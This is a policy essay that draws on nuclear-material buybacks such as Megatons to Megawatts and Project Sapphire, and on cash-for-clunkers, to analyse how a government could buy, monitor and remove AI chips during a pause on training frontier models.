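A buyer could pay for chips in kind, as Ukraine was paid in reactor fuel. A state that surrendered its chips could receive computing time for its hospitals, universities and companies from a monitored facility abroad. It would keep some of the benefit of AI without having hardware on which it could secretly train a model. But the host state would still have such hardware and could cut off the service. Ukraine accepted a similar dependence on Russia for fuel, although Russia had at times reduced gas supplies to Ukraine. A facility under joint control, or several in different countries, would reduce the risk.

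Small instalments would limit what either side could lose. Suppose a state agreed to surrender 500,000 H100-equivalents at the replacement price of $17,200 each. Paying for them all in advance would put $8.6 billion at risk. If the buyer instead received ten equal shipments and paid for each shortly before it arrived, it would never have more than $860 million at risk (own arithmetic). Paying after inspection would shift the risk to the seller, and a rich state could bear that risk more easily than a poor one.

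A chip programme would need much stronger audit rights than the Pentagon had over Russia's rocket fuel, heptyl. Inspectors should be able to count the chips before the first payment, test a sample and return at short notice until the chips have been removed or destroyed. The agreement should require the chips to be delivered, specify what happens if any go missing, and bind whoever controls them, which may be a company or a defence ministry rather than the agency that signs. Heptyl became valuable only when demand for space launches used up Russia's supply, but working chips are valuable from the start, so their owners would always have a reason to keep using them.

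Inspectors could easily verify the destruction of any chip they had in hand. That would be little evidence that the state had declared all its chips, which are much easier to hide than missile silos or submarines. The risk that the state would replace what it destroyed is also greater than it was with Ukraine, which had no industry to make new warheads.

The way the negotiators handled ownership could help with smuggled chips. Washington might pay a foreign government for such chips without accepting that the holder had acquired them lawfully. But any payment would reward smuggling, so the price would have to be low or the offer subject to a cut-off date.

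A state that gives up its chips may also fear falling behind countries that keep theirs. A written assurance would probably not satisfy it, since Russia invaded Ukraine despite having given one. Rivals could instead surrender chips in matching stages, so that each could stop if the other did. This would give less protection to a small state with few chips to withhold, which might reasonably insist on keeping some in a monitored facility on its own territory.

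## Buying weapons uranium and selling it as fuel: Megatons to Megawatts

Nunn-Lugar mostly paid to destroy hardware that had no other buyer. Under a separate agreement of February 1993, the United States bought uranium from Russia's arsenal that it could resell. Over 20 years Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU), enough for about 20,000 warheads, and an American company sold the result to power stations as fuel. The programme, known informally as Megatons to Megawatts, is the closest precedent for a chip buyback that recovers its cost, because fuel customers paid almost the whole bill.

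### From a hotel corridor to a contract

The idea came from Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He calculated that the HEU in one warhead would be worth more than half a million dollars as reactor fuel. He also feared that newly poor Soviet weapons scientists would look for work abroad, according to The Tech (2014), the institute's student newspaper.

On 19 October 1991, Neff spoke with Viktor Mikhailov, the head of the Soviet weapons programme, at a meeting of nuclear experts in a Washington hotel. According to Neff's account in *The End of the HEU Deal* (Combs, 2013), Mikhailov asked how much HEU he could sell. Neff, who knew little about Soviet production, suggested 500 tonnes and was surprised when Mikhailov said he could do that. Five days later the New York Times published Neff's proposal.

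American agencies could not agree on how to respond. In the spring of 1992 Neff wrote to Mikhailov that officials in Washington would find it easier to react to a Russian proposal than to make their own. Neff later admitted this was "stretching things a bit". Mikhailov proposed a deal that July, and negotiators had a draft by the end of August.

The six-page agreement set a pace of 10 tonnes of HEU a year for five years and 30 tonnes a year after that, according to *Energy from Bombs* (Timbie 2004), a history by a State Department adviser. The commercial contract was nearly an inch thick. Its terms were ready in May 1993, but the US government withheld permission to sign until Ukraine agreed to give up its warheads. The companies signed on 14 January 1994, the same day as the three presidents.

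### From warhead to power station

The table lists what monitors could check in 1999 at each step as the uranium moved through the plants. It is based on GAO's *Status of Transparency Measures for U.S. Purchase of Russian Highly Enriched Uranium* (1999).

| Step | Place | What monitors could check |
|---|---|---|
| Workers dismantle the warheads | Four Russian weapons plants | Nothing |
| Workers cut the HEU parts into metal shavings | Ozersk, Seversk | The sealed containers before cutting and the shavings afterwards |
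| Furnaces turn the shavings into an oxide, and chemical treatment removes impurities | Ozersk, Seversk | The process, the records and the enrichment level |
| Fluorine turns the oxide into uranium hexafluoride, a gas when heated | Seversk, Zelenogorsk | The process, the records and the enrichment level |
| The HEU gas mixes with weakly enriched uranium | Seversk, Zelenogorsk, Novouralsk | The enrichment level of the HEU and the product |
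| Trains and ships carry the product to the United States in steel cylinders | Via St Petersburg | Records of each cylinder's contents |
| Factories make fuel pellets and assemblies for power stations | Five American sites | Russian monitors could check that the uranium became reactor fuel |

Natural uranium could not serve as the diluting material. Weapons uranium contains too much of two unwanted isotopes, U-234 and U-236, and the mixture would have failed the standards for reactor fuel. Russia instead took waste from its old enrichment plants and enriched it to 1.5 percent U-235. A year's supply combined 30 tonnes of HEU with 885 tonnes of this material:

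(30 × 90% + 885 × 1.5%) / 915 = 4.4% U-235

This was an inefficient way to make fuel, and it made sense only because the purpose was to get rid of the HEU. Timbie's figures imply that preparing the diluting material took nearly three quarters as much enrichment work as the finished product contained.

Monitoring started late. About a third of the fuel that arrived from 1995 to 1998 came from plants where the checks were not yet in force. American officials had accepted this to get the material out of Russia quickly. In October 1996 Russia agreed to stronger measures, including American detectors, in return for a $100 million advance on future deliveries. The United States also opened a permanent office at Novouralsk and installed instruments on the pipes there, two years late, to measure the mixing continuously. Other plants got the instruments even later. In the programme's later years,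 monitors made 24 visits a year, according to Oak Ridge Today's *Deliveries are 95 percent complete*.

The checks gave good evidence that Russia was diluting weapons-grade uranium, but much weaker evidence that the uranium came from dismantled warheads. Americans never saw the dismantling, and the instruments on the pipes could not show where the HEU came from. This gap was tolerable for the main purpose, because Russia had apparently stopped making HEU for weapons in 1988, so every tonne it diluted reduced a fixed stock.

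### Who paid whom

A power company usually buys natural uranium from a mine and pays a separate company to enrich it. The fee depends on the amount of enrichment work, measured in separative work units (SWU). Enrichment made up about two thirds of the value of the Russian fuel, and natural uranium made up the rest.

The United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), a government company that took over the Energy Department's enrichment business in 1993, bought the fuel from Tenex, a Russian state exporter. When a power company sent USEC natural uranium for enrichment, USEC could deliver Russian fuel instead of enriching the uranium itself, and still collect its normal fee. USEC paid Tenex for the enrichment work within 60 days, at a starting price of $82.10 per SWU. The power company's natural uranium remained unused at USEC's plant. Russia had supplied an equal amount in the fuel, so it expected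 payment for that too.

The early deliveries appear below, from GAO's *Implications of the U.S. Purchase of Russian Highly Enriched Uranium* (2000).

| Year | HEU due (tonnes) | HEU diluted (tonnes) | USEC's payment for enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 10 | 6.1 | $92 million |
| 1996 | 12 | 12.0 | $182 million |
| 1997 | 18 | 13.4 | $206 million |
| 1998 | 24 | 19.1 | $300 million |
| 1999 | 30 | 24.3 | $381 million |
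| 2000 (to October) | 30 | 27.9 | $443 million |

The last cylinders reached the United States in late 2013. When the companies signed the contract, Russia could expect about $12 billion. Interfax's *Russia could receive $17 bln from megatons-to-megawatts deal* (2013) reports a Tenex estimate of $17 billion, including $13 billion in cash for the Russian budget. Most of the other $4 billion is probably natural uranium that went back to Russia. Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Shipment Completes Megatons to Megawatts Program* (2013) puts USEC's purchases at about $8 billion, so other buyers of natural uranium presumably supplied much of the remaining cash, roughly $5 billion. The $13 billion is equivalent to $26 million per tonne of HEU, or $650,000 per warhead (own arithmetic), which is close to what Neff had predicted.

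From the late 1990s the fuel generated nearly 10 percent of American electricity. Over the life of the programme it met about a third of American reactors' enrichment needs, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Megatons to Megawatts program will conclude at the end of 2013* (2013). Timbie gives a higher share, 45 percent, for the early 2000s, when deliveries were at full pace.

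### Trade restrictions and the unpaid third

American trade law almost blocked the sale. In 1991 Soviet exporters were undercutting American uranium by as much as 70 percent, and a group of uranium producers and enrichment workers filed a complaint. The Commerce Department responded in June 1992 by demanding a deposit of 116 percent of the value of any uranium from Russia, which in practice kept it out. In October the department agreed to let in enrichment work from weapons uranium without limit, but it set the quota for natural uranium at zero whenever the market price was below $13 a pound, and the price stayed well below that.

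Russia therefore received only two thirds of the fuel's value when deliveries began in 1995. The contract required USEC to pay for the natural uranium once USEC used or sold it, but USEC had no use for it and the quota prevented Russia from selling it. On those terms, Russia might have had to wait until 2013 for about $4 billion.

Congress tried to solve the problem in 1996 by giving Russia ownership of the natural uranium and a quota that would grow from 4 percent of the American market in 1998 to 37 percent in 2009. Three Western companies, Cameco, Cogema and Nukem, negotiated to buy most of the uranium. They reached a preliminary agreement in June 1998, but it collapsed within a month when the industry learned how much natural uranium the Energy Department had given USEC. USEC had received about 73 million pounds, roughly a year and a half of purchases by American power companies (own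 arithmetic), and planned to sell it. The Western companies expected prices to fall and no longer wanted to guarantee Russia a minimum price.

Russia halted deliveries for much of 1997 and again from August 1998 to March 1999. A Russian law against the theft of state assets prohibited exports without a contract for payment. A committee chairman in the Russian parliament also argued for withdrawing from the programme. Rybachenkov, who spoke for the foreign ministry at the hearing, replied that Russia would still have about 700 tonnes of HEU and that its nuclear industry badly needed the money, as he and Pavlov recall in *The U.S.-Russian Uranium Deal*. Parliament rejected the proposal.

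The two governments and the companies settled the dispute in March 1999. The United States paid $325 million for the natural uranium from the 1997 and 1998 deliveries and promised to keep it off the market for ten years, along with a similar amount of its own. The Western companies got an option to buy most later deliveries at a market-linked price with a minimum, and Russia could take home whatever they declined. The companies bought little at first, but prices rose, and by 2002 they had committed to buying most of their share through 2013.

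USEC's *Final Megatons to Megawatts Shipment Completes Historic Program* (2013) says the programme cost taxpayers nothing. That leaves out the $325 million, as well as the $44 million the Energy Department spent on monitoring up to 1998. Even so, the public cost was small compared with what customers paid.

Shipments stopped again in May 2000 because Russia feared that Noga, a Swiss company, would seize the uranium payments. Noga had won an arbitration case against Russia and was suing in American courts to collect. President Clinton issued an order that protected the payments and the uranium from creditors, and deliveries resumed. A government buying chips from a heavily indebted state might need to do the same.

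### A private company with a public task

USEC was an awkward choice of buyer because it also ran enrichment plants. Russian fuel displaced its own production and raised the cost of each unit it still made. Neff's 2001 article *Decision Time for the HEU Deal* reports that in 1996, while the US government still owned USEC, Russia offered to dilute 18 tonnes a year and the company agreed to take only 12. Government pressure raised the 1997 figure only to 13.4 tonnes.

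The government sold USEC to private investors in July 1998 and raised about $1.9 billion. The company's first duty was now to its shareholders. The price it paid Russia was fixed until 2001, except for inflation adjustments, while the market price of enrichment fell. In 1999 USEC threatened to resign as the American buyer unless the government paid it $200 million. GAO found that USEC was not losing money on Russian fuel, because most of its customers were still paying higher prices under old contracts. USEC wanted compensation for profits it had expected but not made. The government interviewed possible replacements, and USEC withdrew its demand.

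The two sides then argued over prices after 2001. USEC proposed paying Russia a three-year average of published market prices, less a discount of 12 or 13 percent. Neff objected that USEC had information that Russia lacked. Soon after making the offer, USEC announced the closure of one of its two plants, and it later asked for import duties on its European competitors. Both steps raised American prices, but the averaging would have delayed any benefit to Russia for years. Neff estimated that USEC would have paid Russia about $73 per SWU in 2001 and resold it for $105.

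The governments approved a similar formula in June 2002, with a provision for adjusting it if Russia seemed likely to receive less than $7.5 billion for enrichment by 2013. The US government had delayed its approval to make USEC commit to building a modern enrichment plant. Timbie, who generally considers the programme a success, thought that continuing to use it as leverage for other aims was risky.

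Cheap Russian fuel also made the United States dependent on a foreign supplier. The government was still trying to reverse this in 2026. Bellona's *European nuclear regulators warn of escalating accident risks in Ukraine this winter* (2026) reports that three companies received contracts that year of roughly $900 million each to expand American enrichment. Megatons to Megawatts was only part of the cause, since USEC's plants dated from the 1950s and could not compete with modern ones.

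### Plutonium had no paying customers

The United States and Russia tried something similar with plutonium and failed. In 2000 each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium, mostly by mixing it with uranium to make reactor fuel. But this mixed fuel costs more to make than ordinary fuel, even if the plutonium is free, so sales to power companies could not cover the cost.

The United States began building a factory for the fuel in South Carolina in 2007. As costs rose, the Obama administration proposed in 2016 to dilute the plutonium with other material and bury it instead. A government could later recover the diluted plutonium for weapons. Russia, which had built its own factory, suspended the agreement in October 2016 and accused the United States of not meeting its obligations. The Trump administration cancelled the American factory in 2018, when the Energy Department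 estimated that the fuel programme would cost another $49 billion and burial would cost $20 billion.

The remaining cost of making fuel was therefore about $1.4 billion per tonne of plutonium, whereas a tonne of HEU had earned Russia $26 million in cash (own arithmetic). Both materials came from warheads and both agreements had the support of two governments, but the plutonium programme needed large appropriations from Congress year after year. Chips are more like HEU in this respect, because customers already pay to use them.

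### Renting out chips after a purchase

A government could buy chips, keep them in monitored facilities and rent them out for permitted work, such as running existing models for hospitals and businesses. Before discounting, the share of the purchase price it would recover is

share recovered = (8,760 × use × net hourly income × years) / price

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and "use" is the fraction of them for which customers pay. For example, a $30,000 chip that earns $1 an hour after running costs, at 70 percent use, brings in $6,132 a year. After four years it has earned about $24,500, or 82 percent of its price. Discounting future income at 10 percent a year lowers this to 65 percent. If the chip's net income also falls by a quarter each year, the government recovers only 46 percent.

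The last three rows of the table are more current. They start from the earlier estimate of a chip's future earnings, about $21,800 per H100-equivalent, which already allows for falling rents.

| Case | Price paid | Net income over four years | Share recovered | Share recovered after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple example, steady income | $30,000 | $24,500 | 82% | 65% |
| Simple example, income falls 25% a year | $30,000 | $16,800 | 56% | 46% |
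| Current estimates | $21,800 | $26,300 | 121% | 100% |
| Current estimates, all rents a quarter lower | $21,800 | $16,700 | 77% | 64% |
| Current estimates, all rents halved | $21,800 | $7,200 | 33% | 28% |

*Own arithmetic, with a discount rate of 10 percent. The last three rows are per H100-equivalent.*

In the third case, the price equals the income the owner would have earned from the chips, so the government would eventually break even if it could rent them out as profitably as the owner. It loses money to the extent that the pause makes the chips less profitable. For the whole stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, the net cost would be about $390 billion if rents fell by a quarter and $780 billion if they fell by half (own arithmetic).

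Rents seem more likely to fall by a quarter than by half. If the other leading developers divide their capacity between training and other work as OpenAI did in 2025, a ban on training would free up roughly a fifth of all running chips (own arithmetic). Rents might fall by more or less than a fifth, depending on how much extra demand lower prices attracted.

Inspection costs would reduce the return further. Up to 1998, monitoring the Russian plants cost the United States about 6 percent of what USEC paid for enrichment. If chip inspections cost the same share of rents, the government would recover about 92 percent in the third case instead of 100 percent (own arithmetic).

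Delay would be much more expensive for chips than it was for uranium. HEU keeps its value in storage, so Russia could stop shipments for seven months and sell the same material later. On current estimates, a chip earns 46 percent of its remaining value in the first year (own arithmetic). If a dispute over who may rent the chips or who receives the money left them idle for that year, nearly half the value of the purchase would be lost.

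USEC's record also matters for choosing who runs the chips a government buys. A government would probably hire the cloud companies that run them today, since few others could do it. But a company that still had its own chips would have reason to give those work first and leave the government's idle. It would also profit if officials relaxed the rules on permitted work. Paying a fixed fee for each government chip in use would help with the first problem but not the second. The government should also arrange a replacement operator in advance. GAO criticised American officials for not doing so when USEC threatened to resign.

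### Why a rented chip is easier to turn back

A bomb-maker cannot use diluted uranium without enriching it again. Re-enriching it takes less work than starting from natural uranium, because most of the effort goes into the early stages of enrichment. Going from 4.4 percent to 90 percent U-235 takes about 61 SWU per kilogram of weapons uranium, compared with 193 from natural uranium (own arithmetic, assuming 0.3 percent U-235 is left in the waste). The 25 kilograms in a typical warhead would need about 1,500 SWU. A country with enrichment plants like Russia's or America's could do that easily, but a thief without a plant could not.

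Dilution therefore protected the uranium mainly against theft. Russia could not easily reverse the sale because the fuel had gone to the United States, where reactors consumed it. Russia, in turn, worried that Americans might enrich the fuel for their own weapons, and its monitors visited American plants seven times between 1996 and 1998.

Renting out a chip does not limit its later use the way diluting uranium does. Running a chatbot leaves the hardware unchanged, so the operator can switch immediately to training a model. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor a chip for as long as it worked, whereas uranium monitors could stop tracking a batch once a reactor had burned it.

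Shipping the chips to the buyer's country would stop the seller from using them again, as it did with the uranium. The United States already had more HEU than it needed, so the Russian fuel added nothing to its military strength. But five million Chinese H100-equivalents in American data centres would strengthen the United States in the technology the pause was meant to restrain. China would have little reason to accept that, even at a good price, unless it or a neutral party shared control of the data centres.

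A government could try to make the chips less suitable for training, for instance by removing the fast connections between servers that large training runs depend on. But technicians could put them back, and some large models need the same connections to answer users. More permanent changes would probably reduce the rent from the chips. Diluting HEU did not reduce its commercial value, because power stations could only use the uranium once it was too weak for a bomb.

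## Buying and removing one exposed stock: Project Sapphire

Project Sapphire is the closest nuclear precedent for buying one owner's chips and taking them away. In November 1994, the United States secretly flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan. The uranium was enough for at least 20 bombs and had been protected by a padlock and a few guards.

### The offer and the samples

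The uranium was in eastern Kazakhstan at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, which had made fuel for a secret class of Soviet submarines. By 1993 the plant was nearly bankrupt, and Kazakhstan was about to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. Its leaders had no use for the uranium and decided to offer it to the United States through an informal channel (Kassenova, *Project Sapphire*, 2022).

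Andy Weber, a diplomat at the American embassy, at first suspected that the offer was one of the many uranium scams of the time. In an interview for Statecraft's *How to Secure Weapons-Grade Uranium*, he recalls his car mechanic asking whether he wanted to buy uranium. The mechanic's contacts led to Ulba's director, Vitaly Mette, and Weber gained Mette's trust over several months of dinners, vodka and hunting. In December 1993 an intermediary passed Weber a note listing 600 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent.

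The US government took no action for a month. In February 1994 Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, visited Washington and agreed to let a technical expert see the material. Weber went to Ulba in March with Elwood Gift, an engineer from the Oak Ridge nuclear complex in Tennessee. They found steel buckets of uranium spread out on plywood, far enough apart to prevent a chain reaction.

The two men chose buckets at random and took eight solid samples. The plant's laboratory analysed some of the material that day, and the samples then went to Oak Ridge. *Analysis of HEU Samples from the Ulba Metallurgical Plant* (Gift, 1994) reports an average of 89.62 percent U-235, which confirmed what the plant had declared. The laboratory also measured contaminants, because the buyer needed to know whether it could store the material safely.

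### A secret negotiation

American officials considered leaving the uranium at Ulba under better guard. According to *Project Sapphire* (Tirpak, 1995), they rejected this because the security work would be expensive, Kazakhstan could not afford the upkeep, and Washington would never be sure that the site was safe. Some officials wanted Russia to take the material back. The Energy Department feared that a purchase would create a market for stolen or abandoned uranium. Weber replied that if people were selling such uranium, the United States should want them to come to Washington first.

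Embassy staff handled the talks, so no visiting delegations attracted attention. An environmental assessment was harder to keep secret, because the law required the government to publish it. Jeff Starr, the Pentagon official in charge, feared a leak could prompt someone else to reach the uranium first, according to the Manassas Journal Messenger's *U.S. team assesses unsafe fuel from ex-Soviet country*.

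The two governments also had to consult Russia, which might claim the uranium and whose airspace the planes would cross. A junior official at the Russian atomic energy ministry asked for a share of the money. Vice President Al Gore then wrote to the Russian prime minister, wording the letter to avoid asking permission, and Nazarbayev telephoned Yeltsin, who promised not to interfere. Russia had agreed by June. *Political Aspects of Kazakhstan's Nuclear Policies* (Laumulin, 1995) reports that Russia had also declined to buy the material, calling it nuclear waste.

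### Packing and flying out the uranium

President Clinton approved the operation on 7 October, and three C-5 military transport planes began leaving the next day with 31 people and a portable processing plant. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Project Sapphire After Action Report*, the team worked 12 hours a day, six days a week, from 14 October to 11 November, moving the material from 1,032 containers into 448 shipping drums. They had to bake some of it dry first. Bad weather and mechanical faults delayed the planes, but the uranium left on 20 and 21 November, and trucks took it from an air base in Delaware to Oak Ridge.

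The report praises the technicians' skill but criticises almost everything about how the team was organised. Team members discussed classified matters in the hotel and called home on the local telephone system. The money for the interpreters and their officer arrived the day before they left. An uncooperative plant employee led two Americans into a building where beryllium and uranium were burning. The report recommends a more experienced commander, with a technical leader under that commander.

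Accounts of the quantity differ somewhat. The after-action report gives 2,200 kg of material containing roughly 600 kg of U-235, while Laumulin gives 558 kg of U-235. *Ulba Metallurgical Plant*, a site history by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American group, gives 581 kg of HEU, or about 520 kg of U-235 at the enrichment Gift measured (own arithmetic). Russian officials insisted that Ulba could have held less than 200 kg of uranium-bearing material, but the samples and the American count make that very unlikely.

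### The price

The United States never published the price, partly because officials feared later sellers would treat it as a minimum. Early press reports gave high figures. The Los Angeles Times' *Secret Operation Safeguarded Uranium* (1994) mentioned several hundred million dollars, and Time's *Arms Control* reported about $100 million in cash and other aid, plus $7 million for the operation. Laumulin estimates $15 million to $30 million, and NTI estimates $10 million to $20 million.

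The lower estimates seem more plausible. At the $26 million per tonne that Russia later earned from its weapons uranium, 581 kg would be worth about $15 million (own arithmetic). The press figures may have included other American aid to Kazakhstan.

Part of the payment came in goods. By August 1997 Kazakhstan had received items including 25 vehicles, 102 computers, 80 printers, 20 cameras and medical supplies. Kassenova adds that some of the help went to medical facilities at the plant and in the region where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons, so the central government was not the only beneficiary.

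### Why the purchase worked

Kazakhstan controlled the uranium completely, unlike the warheads on its territory, which Russian forces still guarded. It wanted to get rid of the material, and the main alternatives to an American purchase were paying for guards or selling to a country such as Iran. Two planes could carry the whole stock. The United States already had a place to store it and experts to handle it.

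The US government moved quickly only after it had decided to act. Ten months passed between the note and the team's arrival, a delay Weber found very frustrating. The uranium reached the United States less than seven weeks after Clinton signed the order.

Project Sapphire did little to reduce the total amount of weapons uranium. Russia's atomic energy minister said in 1993 that his country held up to 1,200 tonnes, according to the National Security Archive (2014), a research library in Washington. The Ulba stock was about 0.05% of that (own arithmetic). Buying it was still worthwhile because the stock was unusually easy to steal.

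### Georgia and Serbia

Later removals used other payment methods and destinations. Georgia had a small stock at a disused research reactor outside Tbilisi, which was almost unguarded during the civil war of the early 1990s. In April 1998 the United States flew 4.3 kg of HEU and 0.8 kg of spent fuel from there to Dounreay in Scotland, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Helps Secure Georgian Nuclear Materials* (1998). Britain agreed to take the material at Clinton's request and planned to use most of it for medical purposes.

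The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that Georgia would receive $125,000 and that transport would cost about $2 million. The payment works out at roughly $29,000 per kilogram of HEU, close to its value as fuel, and the transport cost is 16 times the payment (own arithmetic). The removal was quick. The American government approved it in early March, about seven weeks before the flight, according to Shelton, Viebrock and colleagues in *Multilateral Nonproliferation Cooperation*.

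The Vinca institute near Belgrade had 48 kg of HEU in unused reactor fuel. It also had corroding spent fuel and an old reactor, and wanted help with both, but the American agencies involved lacked the authority to pay for this clean-up. NTI promised $5 million of private money for it, and the Serbian side agreed to release the HEU. In August 2002 Serbian, American and Russian officials moved the HEU to Dimitrovgrad in Russia, which had supplied the fuel and could dilute it.

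| Removal | Material | Destination | What the owner received | Cost of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan, 1994 | about 600 kg of HEU | United States | probably $10 million to $30 million in cash and goods | $7 million |
| Georgia, 1998 | 4.3 kg of HEU and some spent fuel | Britain | $125,000 | about $2 million |
| Serbia, 2002 | 48 kg of HEU | Russia | $5 million pledge for clean-up | mostly paid by the US government |

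A third country can also make removal acceptable to an owner that distrusts the buyer. In 2026 Kazakhstan offered to store Iran's enriched uranium at Ulba as part of a peace deal with the United States, as RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire* reports.

### Three owners who might sell their chips

A cloud company that is running out of money could be in a similar position to Ulba. If it had 4,000 H100s, it could reach the MIRI draft's forbidden training level in about three days. Buying the chips at the replacement price used earlier would cost $69 million. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kg, so all 4,000 chips in their servers would weigh about 65 tonnes and fit on a few lorries (own arithmetic).

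Unlike Ulba, the company would have plenty of lawful buyers for its stock. If it were already bankrupt, an American court would normally require public notice before a sale of this size, and other AI companies could outbid the government. The government would need money and authority ready in advance. Delay would also reduce the chips' value. Over ten months, chips that cost $69 million new would lose about $11 million of book value on a five-year depreciation schedule (own arithmetic).

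A university with only a few hundred chips might prefer computing time to cash, because its researchers would still need computing. The buying government could offer a small state both a payment and storage in a third country that both sides trust. The state might also want help with something else, as Serbia did, so the buyer should ask before settling on a price.

### What to settle before pickup

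The government should first establish who owns the chips. A lessor or lender may have a claim on a cloud company's hardware. A university that bought equipment with a federal grant may owe the funding agency a share of the proceeds. A small state may need US permission to send American chips abroad. Any of these parties could stop a shipment at the last minute. For the same reason, American officials spoke to Russia months before the planes left for Kazakhstan.

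Both sides then need an inventory. At Ulba, plant staff had tracked the uranium in handwritten record books, according to The Moscow Times, and the Americans removed more than the declared amount, according to Transitions. Gift's eight samples showed that the plant had weapons-grade uranium, but they were too few to check every container. If one bucket in 20 had held something else, eight random samples would have had about a one in three chance of including such a bucket (own arithmetic).

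Chips can be counted much more accurately. Inspectors can read each chip's serial number and run a short test to see whether it works. An H100 also contains a cryptographic key from the factory that can prove its identity, which makes it hard to pass off another chip as an H100. The contract should set a price for each working chip, so that correcting a miscount changes the payment without renegotiating the deal. Inspecting the listed chips would not reveal any that the seller had left off the list. To find those, inspectors would have to compare the list with invoices, the manufacturer's sales records and the site's electricity use.

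The data on the machines need separate treatment. A chip's memory empties when the power goes off, but the servers contain drives that may hold customers' files, medical records or the weights of AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). Customers need time to copy their work. The owner can then erase the drives, or remove and destroy them. If officials suspect that someone has broken the pause, they should copy the activity logs before the owner does this, under legal rules that protect unrelated data. The contract should say whether the seller may keep copies of model weights, which it could run on other chips.

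Chips are simpler to transport than the uranium was, but theft is a similar problem. Tirpak points out that once the uranium was in its drums, anyone could handle it, including a thief. A crated server is just as easy to move and much easier to sell. Staff should scan every serial number at loading and again on arrival, and seal the lorries for the journey. The government could place the money with a neutral agent, who would pay the seller once the two sets of serial numbers matched. The contract should also specify who bears any loss in transit and who may open the crates afterwards.

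### Owners that want to keep their chips

This method would not work with an owner like Google. If Google still has a quarter of the world's stock, it owns 12.5 million H100-equivalents. Based on the earlier estimate of future earnings, it would want at least $270 billion for them (own arithmetic). It would probably want more because, unlike Kazakhstan with its uranium, it needs the chips for its products.

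Every step of Project Sapphire also depended on the owner's help. Kazakh officials let the Americans take samples, work inside the plant for weeks and drive to the airport on closed roads under armed escort. An unwilling company could refuse to show its inventory, and its chips would be spread over many data centres. A government would then need a court order or a treaty with inspections, and would again face the problems of compulsory purchase.

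The main danger at Ulba was that someone else would get the uranium. Large data centres are well guarded, and the main concern during a pause would instead be that their owners might use the chips for forbidden training. A voluntary purchase would not prevent this if the owner declined to sell.

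## Cash-for-clunkers and the problem of replacement

Kazakhstan could not replace the uranium it sold, but a company that sells its AI chips can spend the money on new ones. The best-studied American government purchase of replaceable machines is the Car Allowance Rebate System, better known as cash-for-clunkers, which paid people to scrap almost 700,000 cars in the summer of 2009. Economists later estimated how many of the subsidised car sales would have happened without the programme, a question that also matters for a chip buyback.

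### How the car scheme worked

Congress created the scheme in June 2009, during a deep recession, to help the car industry and get inefficient vehicles off the road. Owners who traded in an old car received $3,500 or $4,500 off a new one. *Subsidizing Replacement of Motor Vehicles*, a review by the Congressional Research Service, counts more than 677,000 rebates.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which ran the scheme, set out the detailed rules in *Requirements and Procedures for Consumer Assistance to Recycle and Save Program* (2009). The old car had to be drivable, less than 25 years old and, in most cases, rated at 18 miles per gallon or less. The same owner had to have kept it registered and insured for the previous year, which prevented people from buying an old car and immediately trading it in. The new vehicle could cost at most $45,000. A new passenger car had to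 achieve at least 22 miles per gallon. It earned the smaller credit if its rating was 4 to 9 miles per gallon higher than the old vehicle's, and the larger credit if the difference was 10 or more. Pickups and sport utility vehicles had easier targets.

Dealers had to destroy the old car's engine by draining the oil, pouring in a sodium silicate solution and running the engine until it seized. The car then went to an approved facility, which could sell many of the parts, but not the engine block, before crushing or shredding the rest.

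The first $1 billion lasted days. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2010) notes that Congress tripled the funding 12 days into the scheme. The scheme closed on 25 August, about a month after it opened, having paid out $2.85 billion.

### How many sales the payments caused

Additionality is the share of a programme's result that would not have happened without the payment. For car sales,

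additionality = extra sales caused by the scheme / sales that received the credit

The Congressional Research Service's *Accelerated Vehicle Retirement for Fuel Economy* cites estimates of 125,000 to 440,000 extra sales. These estimates imply that between 18 and 65 percent of the subsidised sales would not have happened otherwise, and that each extra sale cost the government between $6,500 and $23,000 (own arithmetic).

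Three groups of economists tried to estimate how many car purchases the scheme caused. Mian and Sufi (2012), in *The Effects of Fiscal Stimulus*, compared 957 American cities. Cities with many clunkers in 2008 had more people who could use the scheme, so their sales should have risen more. From this difference, they estimated that the scheme caused 370,000 extra purchases in July and August 2009, or 55 percent of the purchases it subsidised. But people in cities with many clunkers then bought fewer cars over the next ten months, which cancelled most of the gain. Mian and Sufi found no effect on employment, house prices or loan defaults. Comparing cities would miss any effect that was equally strong everywhere.

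*Evaluating "Cash-for-Clunkers"* (Li, Linn and Spiller, 2013) compared American sales with those in Canada, which had no scheme of similar size. It used the change in Canadian sales to estimate how American sales would have changed without the programme, a method called difference-in-differences. Its estimate of the gain in July and August was also about 370,000 sales. An earlier version by Li and colleagues put the gain for June to December at only 250,000, because some of the summer's buyers would otherwise have bought in the autumn. The method's weakness is that the recession may have affected the two countries differently.

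*Cash for Corollas* (Hoekstra, Puller and West, 2017) used a regression discontinuity design to compare Texas households whose old cars were just below or just above the fuel-economy limit. Households with 18-mpg cars could get the credit, while otherwise similar households with 19-mpg cars could not. More than half of the credits went to households that would have bought a car during the two months of the programme anyway, and the rest went to households that would have bought one within the next eight months.

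The scheme also steered people towards smaller cars, which cost $7,600 less on average. Hoekstra and colleagues estimate that the $3 billion programme, which was meant to stimulate spending on new cars, reduced it by $5 billion. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If the scheme changed the type of car but not the number sold over ten months, the loss is 677,000 × $7,600, or $5.1 billion (own arithmetic). Both national figures assume that other buyers behaved like Texans near the cutoff.

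| Study | Comparison | Outcome measured | Effect in July and August 2009 | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mian and Sufi | Cities with more or fewer clunkers | Cars bought | 370,000 extra | Mostly gone within ten months |
| Li and colleagues | United States and Canada | New vehicle sales | 370,000 extra | 250,000 extra by December, in the earlier version |
| Hoekstra and colleagues | Households on either side of the fuel-economy limit | Purchases and spending | Less than half of the credits caused a purchase | No extra cars after ten months, and lower spending |

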